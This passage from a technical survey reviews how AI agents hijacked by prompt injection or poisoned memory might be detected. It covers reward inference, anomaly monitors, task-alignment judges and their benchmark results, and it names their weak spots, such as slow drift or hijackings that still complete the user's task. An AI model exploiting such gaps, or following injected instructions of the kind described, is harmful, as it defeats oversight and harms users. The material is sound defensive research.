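Inverse reinforcement learning does not require a list of possible goals. The observer knows which states the agent can be in, which actions it can take and where they lead, but not the *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each state. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out to find all the reward functions under which an observed *policy*, the agent's rule for choosing actions, would be optimal.

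A great many reward functions usually fit an agent's observed behavior. For example, a reward function that gives the same number to everything makes all behavior optimal, so it fits whatever the agent does (Amin and Singh, 2016, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by preferring a reward that separates the observed policy as clearly as possible from worse ones. This is a useful way to get an answer, but the agent's real reward may not have that property.

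Later work often assumes that the agent chooses better actions more often but not always. A constant reward would then lead to random behavior, so purposeful behavior rules it out. The ambiguity that remains has an exact form. For a reward that stays fixed over time, the result in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces to

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + \nu(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\nu(s')] .$$

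Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, $s'$ is the state that follows, and $\gamma$ is the weight of future rewards relative to present ones. The function $\nu$ can be anything, and each choice gives a different reward that produces the same behavior.

In the airport hall, one traveler might receive a reward only for reaching gate A. Another might also receive a bonus for every step toward the gate and lose the same amount for every step away. With suitable bonuses, the two would walk identically. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, stress that even perfect information about optimal behavior does not identify the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no estimator can tell the two rewards apart because both produce exactly the same distribution of data.

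### Agents that may not be rational

All these methods assume something about how well the agent pursues its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider what happens without any such assumption. They describe an agent as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the reward and the planner $p$ turns it into a policy, with whatever biases and mistakes the agent has. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

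Any reward fits any behavior, given a suitable planner. A traveler who walks to gate A may want to be there and plan well, or may want to be anywhere else and plan as badly as possible. If a planner and reward $(p, R)$ fit the behavior, so do $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ is a planner that does for each reward what $p$ would do for its opposite. The traveler may also want nothing and walk to gate A by habit.

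Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails here when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward together. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few instructions, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The explanation in which the traveler wants nothing is close to the simplest possible, because the program needs to describe only the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they do not prove, that a realistic account of human biases and values is considerably more complicated than these degenerate explanations.

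Observing the agent in more environments may not help either, because the perverse explanation can fit its behavior in all of them. The observer needs an assumption that doesn't come from the behavior, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often make the same ones.

The objection is strongest for its original subject, human values, because people make systematic mistakes. It is weaker for an AI agent that has competently done thousands of tasks for principals who told it what they wanted. From that record, the observer has independent grounds to rule out a planner that always does the opposite of what its reward requires. Competence therefore makes an agent's goals easier to infer from its actions, even though it makes a hijacking hard to notice through errors. The assumption of competence still rests on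 the agent's past behavior, and a hijacked agent may pursue its new goal less efficiently than its old one.

### How much of the ambiguity matters

An observer can deal with the remaining ambiguity by adding prior knowledge. Ramachandran and Amir combine a prior with the evidence from an expert's actions to compute a probability for each possible reward function, much as Ramírez and Geffner do for goals. This helps when the actions provide some evidence. But if two reward functions produce the same behavior, the evidence multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as in the prior.

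Observing the same agent in several environments can remove some kinds of ambiguity about its reward if the agent is rational. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids that have the same features in different layouts. Behavior in the first grid narrows down the reward enough to predict behavior in both, but behavior in the second leaves more rewards possible and can lead to wrong predictions in the first. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which the policies of two agents with the same reward identify that reward up to a constant. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that observing sufficiently different environments can guarantee correct predictions in other environments, even if the reward is not completely identified.

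A principal could study an agent's assigned goal by observing the agent on many kinds of work. But an intruder's goal may appear in only one run, in one environment, so the monitor would have nothing to compare it with.

The best reply is that an observer often doesn't need the exact reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare what a source of data can reveal with what a particular use of the reward requires. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) develops the same idea. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward $R$ produces and $g(R)$ the answer the observer wants. The ambiguity is harmless if

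$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2) ,$$

that is, if all rewards that fit the data give the same answer.

A monitor that predicts which gate a traveler will reach can ignore whether the reward includes a bonus for each step toward gate A, because the traveler goes to A with or without it. It can also ignore whether every reward is multiplied by ten, if the traveler always takes the best route. But during the four shared steps up the hall, the observations don't determine the destination, because a reward for reaching A and a reward for reaching B produce the same steps. After the turn they do, provided the observer can rule out detours and other destinations. A monitor can therefore ignore much of the ambiguity that the theorems describe, but it may have to wait until the two goals require different actions.

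### Rewards that change over time

The usual form of inverse reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward, as goal recognition assumes a fixed goal. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* drops this assumption and gives the reward a separate value $r_t$ at each step:

$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\nu_{t+1}(s')] .$$

The arbitrary function $\nu_t$ can now also change from step to step, except that it is 0 at the end of the task. So even an agent whose behavior never changes is consistent with a reward that changes at every step. Conversely, a policy can change while the reward stays the same, because less time remains. For example, a traveler who wants to catch a flight may browse the shops at first and walk to the gate as boarding time approaches.

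The paper adds priors of sparsity and low rank to choose among these explanations. A sparsity prior assigns higher probability to explanations in which most quantities are zero. When it is applied to the differences between one step's reward and the next, it favors a reward that rarely changes. This fits a hijacking, which may involve a single abrupt change, better than gradual goal drift, which involves many small ones.

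The formula also requires the whole policy at every step, including the probabilities of actions the agent did not take. A monitor following one run observes only one action per step. When a traveler turns left at the top of the hall, the monitor can't tell whether the traveler would have turned left 60 percent of the time or 95 percent. If the switch is scheduled, the monitor might have many runs in which the goal changes at the same point, and it could estimate the probabilities from those. An intruder can attack at any step, and perhaps only once, so the monitor would instead have to combine evidence from neighboring steps and assume that the goal stays constant across them.

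## Monitors trained on an AI agent's normal runs

Goal recognition needs a list of possible goals, and nobody can write a complete one for an AI agent. Some monitors avoid the list by learning what an agent's normal runs look like and raising an alarm when a run departs from them. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) is the most detailed test of this approach. It uses a prediction, a residual and a CUSUM, the same tools used to detect faults in factories.

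### From a step to an alarm

Dubey's monitor describes each step of a run with at least 43 numbers, in three groups called channels:

$$x_t = [\,e_t;\; u_t;\; m_t\,] .$$

The 32 numbers in $e_t$ summarize the step's text by applying a fixed formula to its three-character fragments. The four in $u_t$ measure how improbable the agent's words were according to its own model. The rest, $m_t$, record the type of action, how long it took, how much text it produced and whether it ended in an error. Later versions add the text that tools return, along with measures such as how closely a step's text resembles the task.

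A behavior-only monitor has no access to the word probabilities behind $u_t$, but removing them from four datasets left the monitor's AUROC unchanged to three decimals.

The monitor then predicts the next step from the steps so far. It uses an *echo-state network*, which mixes each new step into a running memory $h_t$ through random connections that never change:

$$h_t = (1-\alpha)\,h_{t-1} + \alpha \tanh(W h_{t-1} + W_{\text{in}}\, x_t), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = A\,[h_t;\, x_t;\, 1] .$$

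The number $\alpha$ sets how fast old steps fade from the memory, and $W$ and $W_{\text{in}}$ are the random connections. Dubey fits only the matrix $A$, by linear regression on healthy runs, which takes 1.7 seconds. Each channel has its own networks and predictions.

The monitor divides the residual of each number by its usual size $\sigma_d$ on a separate set of healthy runs. It squares the results, takes the largest in the channel, and averages this over $K$ networks with different random connections:

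$$q_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_d \left(\frac{\hat{x}^{(k)}_{t,d} - x_{t,d}}{\sigma_d}\right)^2 .$$

Each channel then gets its own CUSUM,

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + z(q_t) - \kappa\big),$$

where $z(q_t)$ is the surprise in standard deviations above its healthy average and $\kappa$ is an allowance subtracted at every step. The monitor's score is the largest of the three sums. Averaging the channels instead would dilute a change that affected only a few of the numbers. For the threshold, Dubey takes a value that only a chosen share of healthy runs, usually 5 percent, ever exceed. This false-alarm budget counts runs rather than steps.

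This monitor can respond to a kind of change that the thermostat's detector could not, because it predicts the agent's own actions as well as their effects. If a new objective makes the agent act differently from its healthy runs, the residual grows. An unfamiliar but legitimate task could also increase the residual, because the monitor has learned mainly what the agent usually does and much less about what the agent's principal wants.

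### What the monitor caught

Dubey collected 2,823 runs in 25 datasets. The agents used three small open models from the Qwen and Llama families, or Google's commercial gemini-2.5-flash, and ran in three software frameworks. In the introduction, Dubey describes 770 of the runs as coming from live agents with real tools, but a later section describes all of them that way. Dubey injected failures partway through runs so that their starting points would be known. The table gives the range of detection rates across nine collections of runs, not all of which contain every type of failure.

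| Injected failure | Share of failed runs detected |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48–100% |
| Cascading tool errors | 17–100% |
| Goal drift | 66–86% on four of five collections |
| Malformed tool results | 5–50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0–20% |

In the example runs Dubey plots, including one with goal drift, the alarm comes one step after the injection. Detection is weakest for failures that change the content an agent works with but not the way it works.

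These rates are better evidence than the paper's headline figure, a 71 percent detection rate at a 5 percent false-alarm budget. The abstract on Hugging Face's page for *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) gives that figure in the same sentence as the 2,823 runs, but according to the body of the paper, it comes from a simulator that generates telemetry without using a language model.

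The monitor also exceeded its false-alarm budget on live agents. In one comparison it caught 54 percent of failures and flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs (17 percent). At that rate, if 1 run in 1,000 were hijacked, fewer than 1 alarm in 150 would be real, even if the monitor caught every hijacking. The budget is hard to keep when the threshold is set from a small sample of healthy runs. Dubey requires at least 15, and with only 15, the threshold depends almost entirely on the one or two that scored highest.

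On the same runs, two simple checks did better than the monitor. One recomputes the total in the agent's answer from the results its tools returned, and it caught 60 percent of the failures. The other checks whether the agent made every tool call the task requires. Together they caught 96 percent of the failures, with no false alarms on the 63 healthy runs. They work because the task determines what a correct run must contain. However, an agent that completed both the user's task and the attacker's would pass both checks.

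The monitor's memory helps more when the run continues for longer after the failure begins. Dubey compared the monitor with a simpler detector that scores each step separately by its distance from the healthy average. The monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when three or fewer steps remained, and 40 points higher when nine or more remained. If an agent completed an attacker's task in two tool calls, a CUSUM would have very little evidence to accumulate.

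### Whether the injected goal drift resembles a hijacking

Dubey's goal-drift result is the closest to a hijacked objective, but the paper does not describe how the injector changed the goal. Dubey uses "goal drift" for abrupt goal changes, while Arike and colleagues use it for a gradual departure. Every monitor in Dubey's study that scores surprise step by step missed slow drift. Only a measure of how consistent the run was with itself detected it, and the signal was weak.

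Dubey's tests are relevant in that an injected prompt can also change an agent's goal abruptly. But Dubey counts a run as positive only if it shifts at some step and then ends in failure. A competent hijacked agent may still finish the user's task, and none of Dubey's results show how the monitor performs on such runs.

The detection rates of 66 to 86 percent are probably too optimistic for a competent hijacking. An agent that moves from project A's files to project B's uses the same commands, reads similar text and gets its results equally fast, so most of the numbers in $x_t$ would barely change. An injection that sent the agent to a different service with different tools would be much easier to detect. An attacker's goal can require either kind of change.

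### A language model as the judge

The usual alternative is to have a second language model judge each step, which costs far more. Dubey tested one such judge, gemini-2.5-flash, on 161 prompts. It caught 55 percent of failures and wrongly flagged 5 percent of healthy cases.

The judge caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18 percent of the cases where corrupted content had entered the agent's context. On the same collection, the monitor caught every case of corrupted content, although elsewhere it did badly on malformed results and wrong documents. The judge's perfect score on goal drift is encouraging, but a judge with a true detection rate of about 84 percent could still catch all 21 cases by luck. The goal drift cases are also the same abrupt changes as before, which a reader may find easy to recognize.

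Because the judge and the monitor miss different failures, Dubey suggests using the monitor to decide when to call the judge. In the first estimate, a simulation that assumed the judge catches 90 percent of failures, this combination made 82 percent of the detections that judging every step would have made, with about 8 percent of the calls. With the judge's measured rates, the share of detections fell to 43 percent, though the combination still saved calls.

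### Normal for one agent only

One monitor's baseline for normal behavior was specific to the agent it was trained on. Dubey calibrated the monitor on an agent running a Qwen model, then tested it on an agent running a Llama model with the same tasks, tools and injections. Its AUROC was 0.527, close to guessing, and it flagged 75 percent of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the Llama agent's own healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.885, so the poor result came from the old calibration rather than from the Llama agent's failures being especially hard to detect.

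Dubey says that the healthy runs used for calibration must also match the agent's deployment in tools, response times and temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's choices are). A company that updates its agent's model or adds a tool would need to collect new healthy runs and confirm that nobody had hijacked the agent in any of them.

Results on data from other research groups were mixed. On AFTraj-2K, a collection of 1,111 healthy and 771 failed runs, the AUROC was a fair 0.745, but at the 5 percent false-alarm budget the monitor detected only 4.8 percent of failures, no better than picking runs at random. The scores still tended to rank failed runs above healthy ones, an odd contrast with the move from Qwen to Llama, but the threshold was poorly placed. The monitor also had little time to detect failures, since 61 percent of the failed runs ended within three steps of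 the failure's onset. In the 7 percent that continued for nine steps or more, it caught about half.

On ATBench, which labels whole runs as safe or unsafe, the monitor detected 31 percent of unsafe runs. Its detection rate was 51 percent when the agent used more privileges than it should have, and 4 percent when the problem was inaccurate information. The privilege result is more relevant to hijacking and suggests that misused permissions leave some trace in telemetry.

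Natural failures were even harder to detect than injected ones. Dubey ran 30 tasks at a high temperature and got 11 natural failures. In seven, the agent stopped without answering, which a simple check for a missing final reply would catch. In three, the agent invented a figure, and the monitor caught one of these. The monitor tended to rate the failures as less suspicious than the healthy runs, with an AUROC between 0.31 and 0.42. Even after recalibration for the higher temperature, it flagged 36 percent of healthy runs. Eleven failures are too few to establish a firm detection rate, but they give no reason to expect the results on injected failures to hold for natural ones.

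Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied natural failures in 95 runs of multi-agent systems. Errors typically entered 18 percent of the way through a run and surfaced much later, so a monitor would often have had many steps in which to catch them. But most were wrong decisions or fabrications about the task, which can leave an agent's routine intact. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs. In 37 of 88 runs, it placed the origin of the error earlier than human labelers had placed the decisive mistake, so estimates of how much time a monitor has also depend on who marks the start.

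A monitor can keep learning after deployment to adapt to changing conditions. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) applies this approach to monitors of robot-control models. In one example, the robot's gripper has worn fingers, which its camera does not show. The updated monitor raises an alarm after 3.5 seconds, while a monitor frozen at deployment never raises one because its score peaks at 0.71, just below its threshold of 0.73. The paper presents this as a selected illustration, not a typical case. Continued learning can also weaken detection. Shi and colleagues found that refitting industrial detectors every hour often made attacks harder to separate from normal operation.

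### Monitors that run on clock time

A CUSUM computed over an agent's steps is unaffected by the time between them. Many other monitors discount old evidence by elapsed time, with a half-life in seconds or minutes. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) shows that such a monitor can fail completely when the agent works faster or slower than the monitor's designer expected.

The simplest monitor in the study counts an agent's errors. After action $i$, its score is

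$$s_i = s_{i-1}\, 2^{-\Delta t / 150} + 0.15\, e_i ,$$

capped at 1. Here $e_i$ is 1 if the action produced an error and 0 otherwise, $\Delta t$ is the time since the previous action in seconds, and 150 seconds is the half-life. The monitor raises an alarm whenever the score is at least 0.7.

If the agent acts every 60 seconds, the score loses 24 percent between actions. Even if every action is an error, the score levels off at $0.15 / 0.24$, or about 0.62, so the alarm can never sound. If the agent acts every 1.5 seconds, the score loses less than 1 percent between actions. A handful of errors is then enough to trigger the alarm, and a score that has reached 1 needs about 50 actions without an error to fall below 0.7. Most of the runs Modgil used had fewer than 50 actions.

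Modgil replayed 20 recorded runs of a coding agent at different speeds, using this monitor and a more elaborate one that models the agent's "frustration." With at most one second between actions, the elaborate monitor crossed its threshold in all 20 runs and then stayed above it almost continuously. It crossed in one run at 60 seconds and in none at 150 seconds or more. It didn't reliably pick out a few moments of trouble at any speed. A CUSUM raised exactly the same alarms at every speed because it counted errors per action, but it raised 26 alarms in a typical run of a few dozen actions, too many for a good monitor.

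To find out which speed was realistic, Modgil timed five debugging runs by an agent using the small model gpt-5.4-mini. The median time between actions was 1.53 seconds, well within the range where the monitor raised constant alarms. A later correction limits this result to the agent and session lengths tested. Agents built on larger models work more slowly, and in a follow-up comparison their sessions were shorter and contained too little evidence for the monitor to raise an alarm.

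An alarm that sounds only when the score rises past the threshold, and resets after the score falls below a lower one, avoided the constant alarms. It fired zero to three times per run at every speed. On the one run that people had labeled, such alarms did not match the moments when annotators thought someone should step in, but the annotators also barely agreed with each other.

Dubey's CUSUM counts steps, so it doesn't have this fault. It can also take the duration of each action as an input, but Dubey drops that from the released configuration because durations depend on the machine.

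### Predicting unsafe states

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) instead uses recorded runs to predict danger. Experts first choose yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and the experts mark some states as unsafe. ProbGuard then counts how often the agent moved from each state to every other state. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of those cases, a probability of 17 percent.

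These probabilities form a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. For any state $s$ that is not itself unsafe, the probability of staying safe satisfies

$$P_{\text{safe}}(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, P_{\text{safe}}(s') ,$$

with $P_{\text{safe}} = 0$ in the unsafe states. ProbGuard intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold. To avoid treating rare events as impossible, it adds a small count to every transition that the experts consider possible.

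In driving simulations, ProbGuard warned of collisions and traffic violations 15.8 seconds ahead in the best case at a threshold that raised no false alarms, and up to 38.7 seconds ahead at stricter thresholds. For household agents, prompting the agent again after a warning cut unsafe behavior by 65 percent and kept 80 percent of the tasks that unmonitored agents completed. Halting the agent cut unsafe behavior by 94 percent but left more tasks unfinished.

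ProbGuard can stop a hijacked agent that is heading for a state experts have listed as unsafe, whatever the reason. It would ignore an agent that reads project B's files unless an expert had marked that as unsafe. Because its predictions come from the agent's past behavior, a hijacked agent in the kitchen gets the same risk estimate as an ordinary one, even if it intends to leave the stove burning. Experts also have to rebuild the list of unsafe conditions for each domain, because a driving agent and a household agent share almost none of them.

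### Learning from labeled mistakes

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on faulty runs as well as normal ones. They took correct runs from an existing collection, inserted an error at a chosen step, and had a language model write the rest of each run. The resulting dataset had 63,484 runs, half normal and half faulty, with the position of every error known. They used it to train a small language model to flag faulty runs and identify the step where the error occurred.

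TrajAD misjudged about 17 percent of test runs, with a precision of 82.9 percent and a recall of 82.5 percent. It identified both the error and the exact step where it occurred in 54 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for the same model without the training. About half of the test runs were faulty. The share is usually lower in real use, so its alarms would be less reliable there.

TrajAD transferred better than Dubey's monitor. A version that had never trained on household tasks detected errors in them almost as well as one that had, although it was worse at finding the exact step. This is the best evidence among these studies that a monitor can learn something general about faulty runs. But the test errors were generated by the same method as the training errors, so the monitor may partly have learned to recognize that method.

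The errors inserted into TrajAD's training data do not include hijacking. They are faulty reasoning or actions, wasted steps, and carrying on when the task is impossible or already done. TrajAD also reads the agent's written thoughts at each step, which many outside monitors would not have. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) also reports high scores on artificial anomalies, with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, between 0.88 and 0.94. Its detector learns only from normal runs and takes 32 milliseconds per check. Neither system has been tested on a competent agent working for someone else.

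### A tool-call pattern for poisoned memory

A monitor can also look for a specific sequence of actions. If an agent follows a poisoned memory's instruction to send something to an attacker whose address is only in the memory store, it has to look up the address first. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested whether such attacks can be detected by looking for a memory lookup followed by an outgoing message.

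When the agent could get the address only through a logged memory tool, the pattern appeared in all 289 successful attacks across four models. Leong points out that this is close to true by definition. But agents doing legitimate work also look things up and then send email. Across 13 models, between 25 and 58 percent of harmless runs showed the same pattern, and in a test with the LangGraph framework, all 60 harmless runs did. If 1 run in 100 were an attack, at most 3.85 percent of the alarms would be real. An earlier version of the paper recommended the pattern as a first filter, but the current version withdraws that recommendation.

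Leong also trained a classifier on the tool calls of 2,520 runs from nine models. It separated successful attacks from unsuccessful ones with an AUROC of 0.99, but the data included no ordinary runs. The runs contained only 22 distinct combinations of the features the classifier used, and a lookup table of those combinations did as well. On another system, whose memory tool had a different name, the classifier caught 0 of 38 attacks. It caught 33 after Leong matched that system's tools to the original ones.

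The pattern also depends on how the agent's software handles memory. In some frameworks, the agent calls a tool to read its memory, and the call appears in the log. Other frameworks insert stored notes into the agent's context automatically, so a log of the agent's tool calls doesn't include the lookup. Operators can record these lookups by also logging the framework's retrievals, which standard telemetry tools already support.

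However, better logging would not reduce the false alarms. When Leong flagged messages by recipient, the rule flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses. Also requiring a memory lookup still flagged 45 percent. An email to a new supplier and an email to a thief can follow the same lookup and go to equally unfamiliar addresses. The user's messages might show which email is legitimate, but Leong's detector does not use those messages.

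## Checking an AI agent's actions against its assigned task

The user's request, which Leong's detector does not use, often shows whether an action is legitimate. Several research groups have built monitors that compare each action with the request. Most of these monitors use a language model as the judge, as Dubey did.

### A judge of task alignment

An injected instruction can call for ordinary work, such as emailing a report, so a check for harm may miss it. In *The Task Shield*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead check whether an agent's actions are relevant to its assigned task.

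In their system, a language model first extracts every instruction from every message. The user's instructions form a set of goals, $T_u$. Any instruction in the agent's plans, its tool calls or the text its tools return has to contribute to at least one of these goals. The model scores the contribution $c(e,t)$ of each instruction $e$ to each goal $t$ between 0 and 1, and the shield adds up the scores:

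$$C(e) = \sum_{t \in T_u} c(e,t) .$$

If the total is 0, the instruction counts as misaligned. The shield withholds a misaligned tool call and sends the agent a warning with a reminder of the user's goals, so the agent can try something else. When a misaligned instruction comes from a tool's output, the agent still receives the output, with a warning attached.

In the cluster example, the goal is to find out why the job in project A failed. Opening the log clearly helps with that. Opening project B's files should score 0, unless the judge infers a reason for it, such as a comparison between the two projects. Any positive total passes. This low threshold lets legitimate steps pass even if they help only indirectly, but the result depends on how readily the judge finds a connection.

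The shield needs the user's messages, the agent's messages and tool calls, and the text the tools return. It is still a behavior-only monitor, though it reads much more than an accounting system would record.

### Rerunning the agent without its task

A hijacked agent's next action depends mostly on the attacker's text and hardly at all on the user's request. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, turn this into a test. Before each action takes effect, their monitor runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden. If the agent makes the same tool call anyway, the call probably came from something it read. In symbols, a successful hijacking means that

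$$P(a_{t+1} \mid T, A, O) \approx P(a_{t+1} \mid O) ,$$

where $a_{t+1}$ is the next action, $T$ the user's task, $A$ the agent's past actions and $O$ everything its tools have returned.

The second run gets all the tool outputs so far, joined into one text, and a neutral request to summarize them and carry out any instructions they contain. Clean material usually contains no instructions, so the second run makes no tool calls. If it does make one, MELON stores it. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers $\phi$ that reflects its meaning, then encodes each stored call $h$ and each call $c$ that the real run proposes. MELON raises an alarm if any pair is similar enough:

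$$\frac{\phi(c)\cdot\phi(h)}{|\phi(c)|\,|\phi(h)|} > 0.8 .$$

The store matters because the real run may do some of the user's work before it follows the injection, whereas the second run has no other work to do. With the planted log entry, the second run would try to open project B's files immediately, and MELON would match that call when the real run made it later. Zhu and colleagues also found that the strongest attack succeeded 1 percent of the time when they compared only tool calls, but 17 percent when they also compared the agent's accompanying text.

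MELON doesn't need access to the model's weights or activations, but it does require running the agent's model again on altered input at every step, which roughly doubles the number of model calls. The company that operates an agent can do this, but a computing center that sees only the agent's commands can't.

The second run tests whether the agent's output still depends on the user's request, much as a watermark in a control system tests whether the system's output still depends on the rightful party's input.

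The proof behind the word "provable" in the paper's title covers a version of the defense in which the monitor averages results over many neutral requests. The main tests used one. If the average similarity is 0.3 for harmless actions and the threshold is 0.5, then with 100 requests the false-alarm probability is at most $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03 percent. This bound requires the 100 results to be independent, which is doubtful because they all come from the same model reading the same text.

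### Tracing an unexpected action to its source

In *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), each time the agent acts, it also lists one to three tools it will probably need next. ActGuard compares the agent's next action with this list before letting it run.

When the agent uses an unlisted tool, the system searches for the passage that caused the mismatch rather than raising an alarm, because agents that aren't under attack also change course often. Wang and colleagues measured how well the lists matched what the agent then did, and got scores of 59 to 72 percent without an attack, depending on the model. Plans made at the start of the task scored only 10 to 16 percent.

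ActGuard cuts the earlier tool outputs into short passages and picks the five most relevant to the action. It then masks each passage $s$ in turn and measures how the probabilities change, using a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, in place of the agent's own. For the tool $f$ that the agent chose and the likeliest listed tool $f^*$, the score is

$$\Delta(s) = \frac{1}{|f|}\log\frac{P(f \mid H)}{P(f \mid H \setminus s)} - \frac{1}{|f^*|}\log\frac{P(f^* \mid H)}{P(f^* \mid H \setminus s)} ,$$

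where $H$ is the request and the history so far, $H \setminus s$ is the same without the passage, and $|f|$ is the number of tokens in the tool's name.

Suppose the agent was likely to list some files but sends an email instead. When a certain passage is in its context, the small model assigns a probability of 0.60 to emailing and 0.10 to listing files. With the passage masked, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.50. If each tool's name is one token long, the score is $\log 20 + \log 5$, or about 4.6. A passage with no influence on the choice would score 0.

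ActGuard sends passages with positive scores to a verifier, by default GPT-5-mini, which reads the user's request and classifies each passage as an injection or not. ActGuard then deletes confirmed injections from the agent's context, and the agent chooses its action again.

A hijacked agent may also use an expected tool for the wrong purpose, such as reading project B's files. When the tool is on the list, ActGuard searches earlier outputs for the source of the action's details, such as an address or a file name, and sends those passages to the verifier. Without this check, the attack success rate on one group of tasks rose from 3 to 24.5 percent.

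Of the three designs, ActGuard interferes most with the agent. It changes the agent's instructions, reads its inputs and edits them.

### What the benchmarks found

All three groups used AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants that do banking, travel, Slack and office work. It combines 97 user tasks with injected tasks to make 629 attack cases. Wang and colleagues also used AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and 560 attack cases. The table gives percentages first without the monitor, then with it.

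| Monitor | Agent's model | Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield (2024) | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 47.7 → 2.1 | 50.1 → 69.8 |
| MELON (2025) | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 16.1 → 0.2 | 69.1 → 58.8 |
| MELON | o3-mini | AgentDojo | 15.8 → 1.0 | 46.5 → 36.3 |
| MELON | Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 28.5 → 1.3 | 54.7 → 46.3 |
| ActGuard (2026) | GPT-4o-mini | AgentDojo | 33.9 → 0.4 | 36.6 → 59.9 |
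| ActGuard | GPT-4o-mini | AgentDyn | 51.1 → 2.1 | 35.4 → 47.5 |
| ActGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | AgentDyn | 14.1 → 2.3 | 7.7 → 26.1 |
| ActGuard | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AgentDyn | 5.4 → 0.0 | 67.7 → 57.5 |

The rows are not directly comparable because MELON's figures are averages over four kinds of injection, while Task Shield's are for the most effective kind. Against that kind, MELON cut GPT-4o's attack success rate from 51 to 1 percent, but task completion fell from 54 to 33 percent. Much of the difference arises because MELON ends the run after an alarm, whereas the other two let the agent continue the user's task.

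Completion rates without any attack better show how much a monitor hinders the agent's normal work. With MELON, GPT-4o's rate fell from 80 to 68 percent. With ActGuard, DeepSeek's fell from 70 to 60 percent, but Gemini's rose from 5 to 27 percent. Removing injections can't explain that rise, since there were none. ActGuard's prompt also tells the agent to keep using tools until the task is finished, which probably helped, so Gemini's row in the table overstates ActGuard's value as a defense.

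False alarms are harder to compare. MELON flagged nine of the 97 harmless tasks, or 9.3 percent, and in all nine the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source. For ActGuard, the closest figure is the verifier's precision of 87.5 percent on AgentDyn, so one in eight of the passages it flagged was harmless. Jia and colleagues measured attack success and task completion rather than false alarms, but their shield may have interfered with legitimate work in the travel tasks. One type of injection never succeeded there even without the shield, yet the shield lowered completion from 77 to 71 percent.

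He, Wang and colleagues found that defenses do worse against attackers who adapt to them (*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, 2026).

### Checks on newer agents

In *Blocking at the Boundary*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. They collected 479 hijacked runs and paired each with a harmless run of the same task. In one hijacked run, the agent pays two refunds owed to customers, then a third refund of $3,612.59 that nobody is owed. It lists all three in an otherwise complete report.

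Their own monitor reviews each action that would change something outside the run or deliver a result. It uses the task and the record up to that point, but not the agent's private reasoning. It divides the action into parts, such as the recipient and the amount, and traces where each part came from and what led the agent to choose it. It blocks the action if untrusted material influenced it in a way the task does not justify. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the monitor blocked 86 percent of the actions that advanced an attack. It wrongly blocked 6.0 percent of the other actions on Claude Code and 7.7 percent on Codex. The best competing monitor using the same judge caught less than half of the attacks and made more false blocks.

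This is good performance for a behavior-only monitor on capable agents. But each run contained about three such actions, so with a 6 percent error rate per action, the monitor would wrongly block at least one action in roughly one in six harmless runs if the errors were independent.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a simpler judge, now in everyday use, that reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the judge to approve an action, and removes tool outputs because injections arrive through them. As a result, the judge can't trace where a detail came from, a step that Liu and colleagues' monitor relies on.

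Anthropic also tried a version that received the tool calls without the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. In this case, information about the task reduced false alarms rather than misses.

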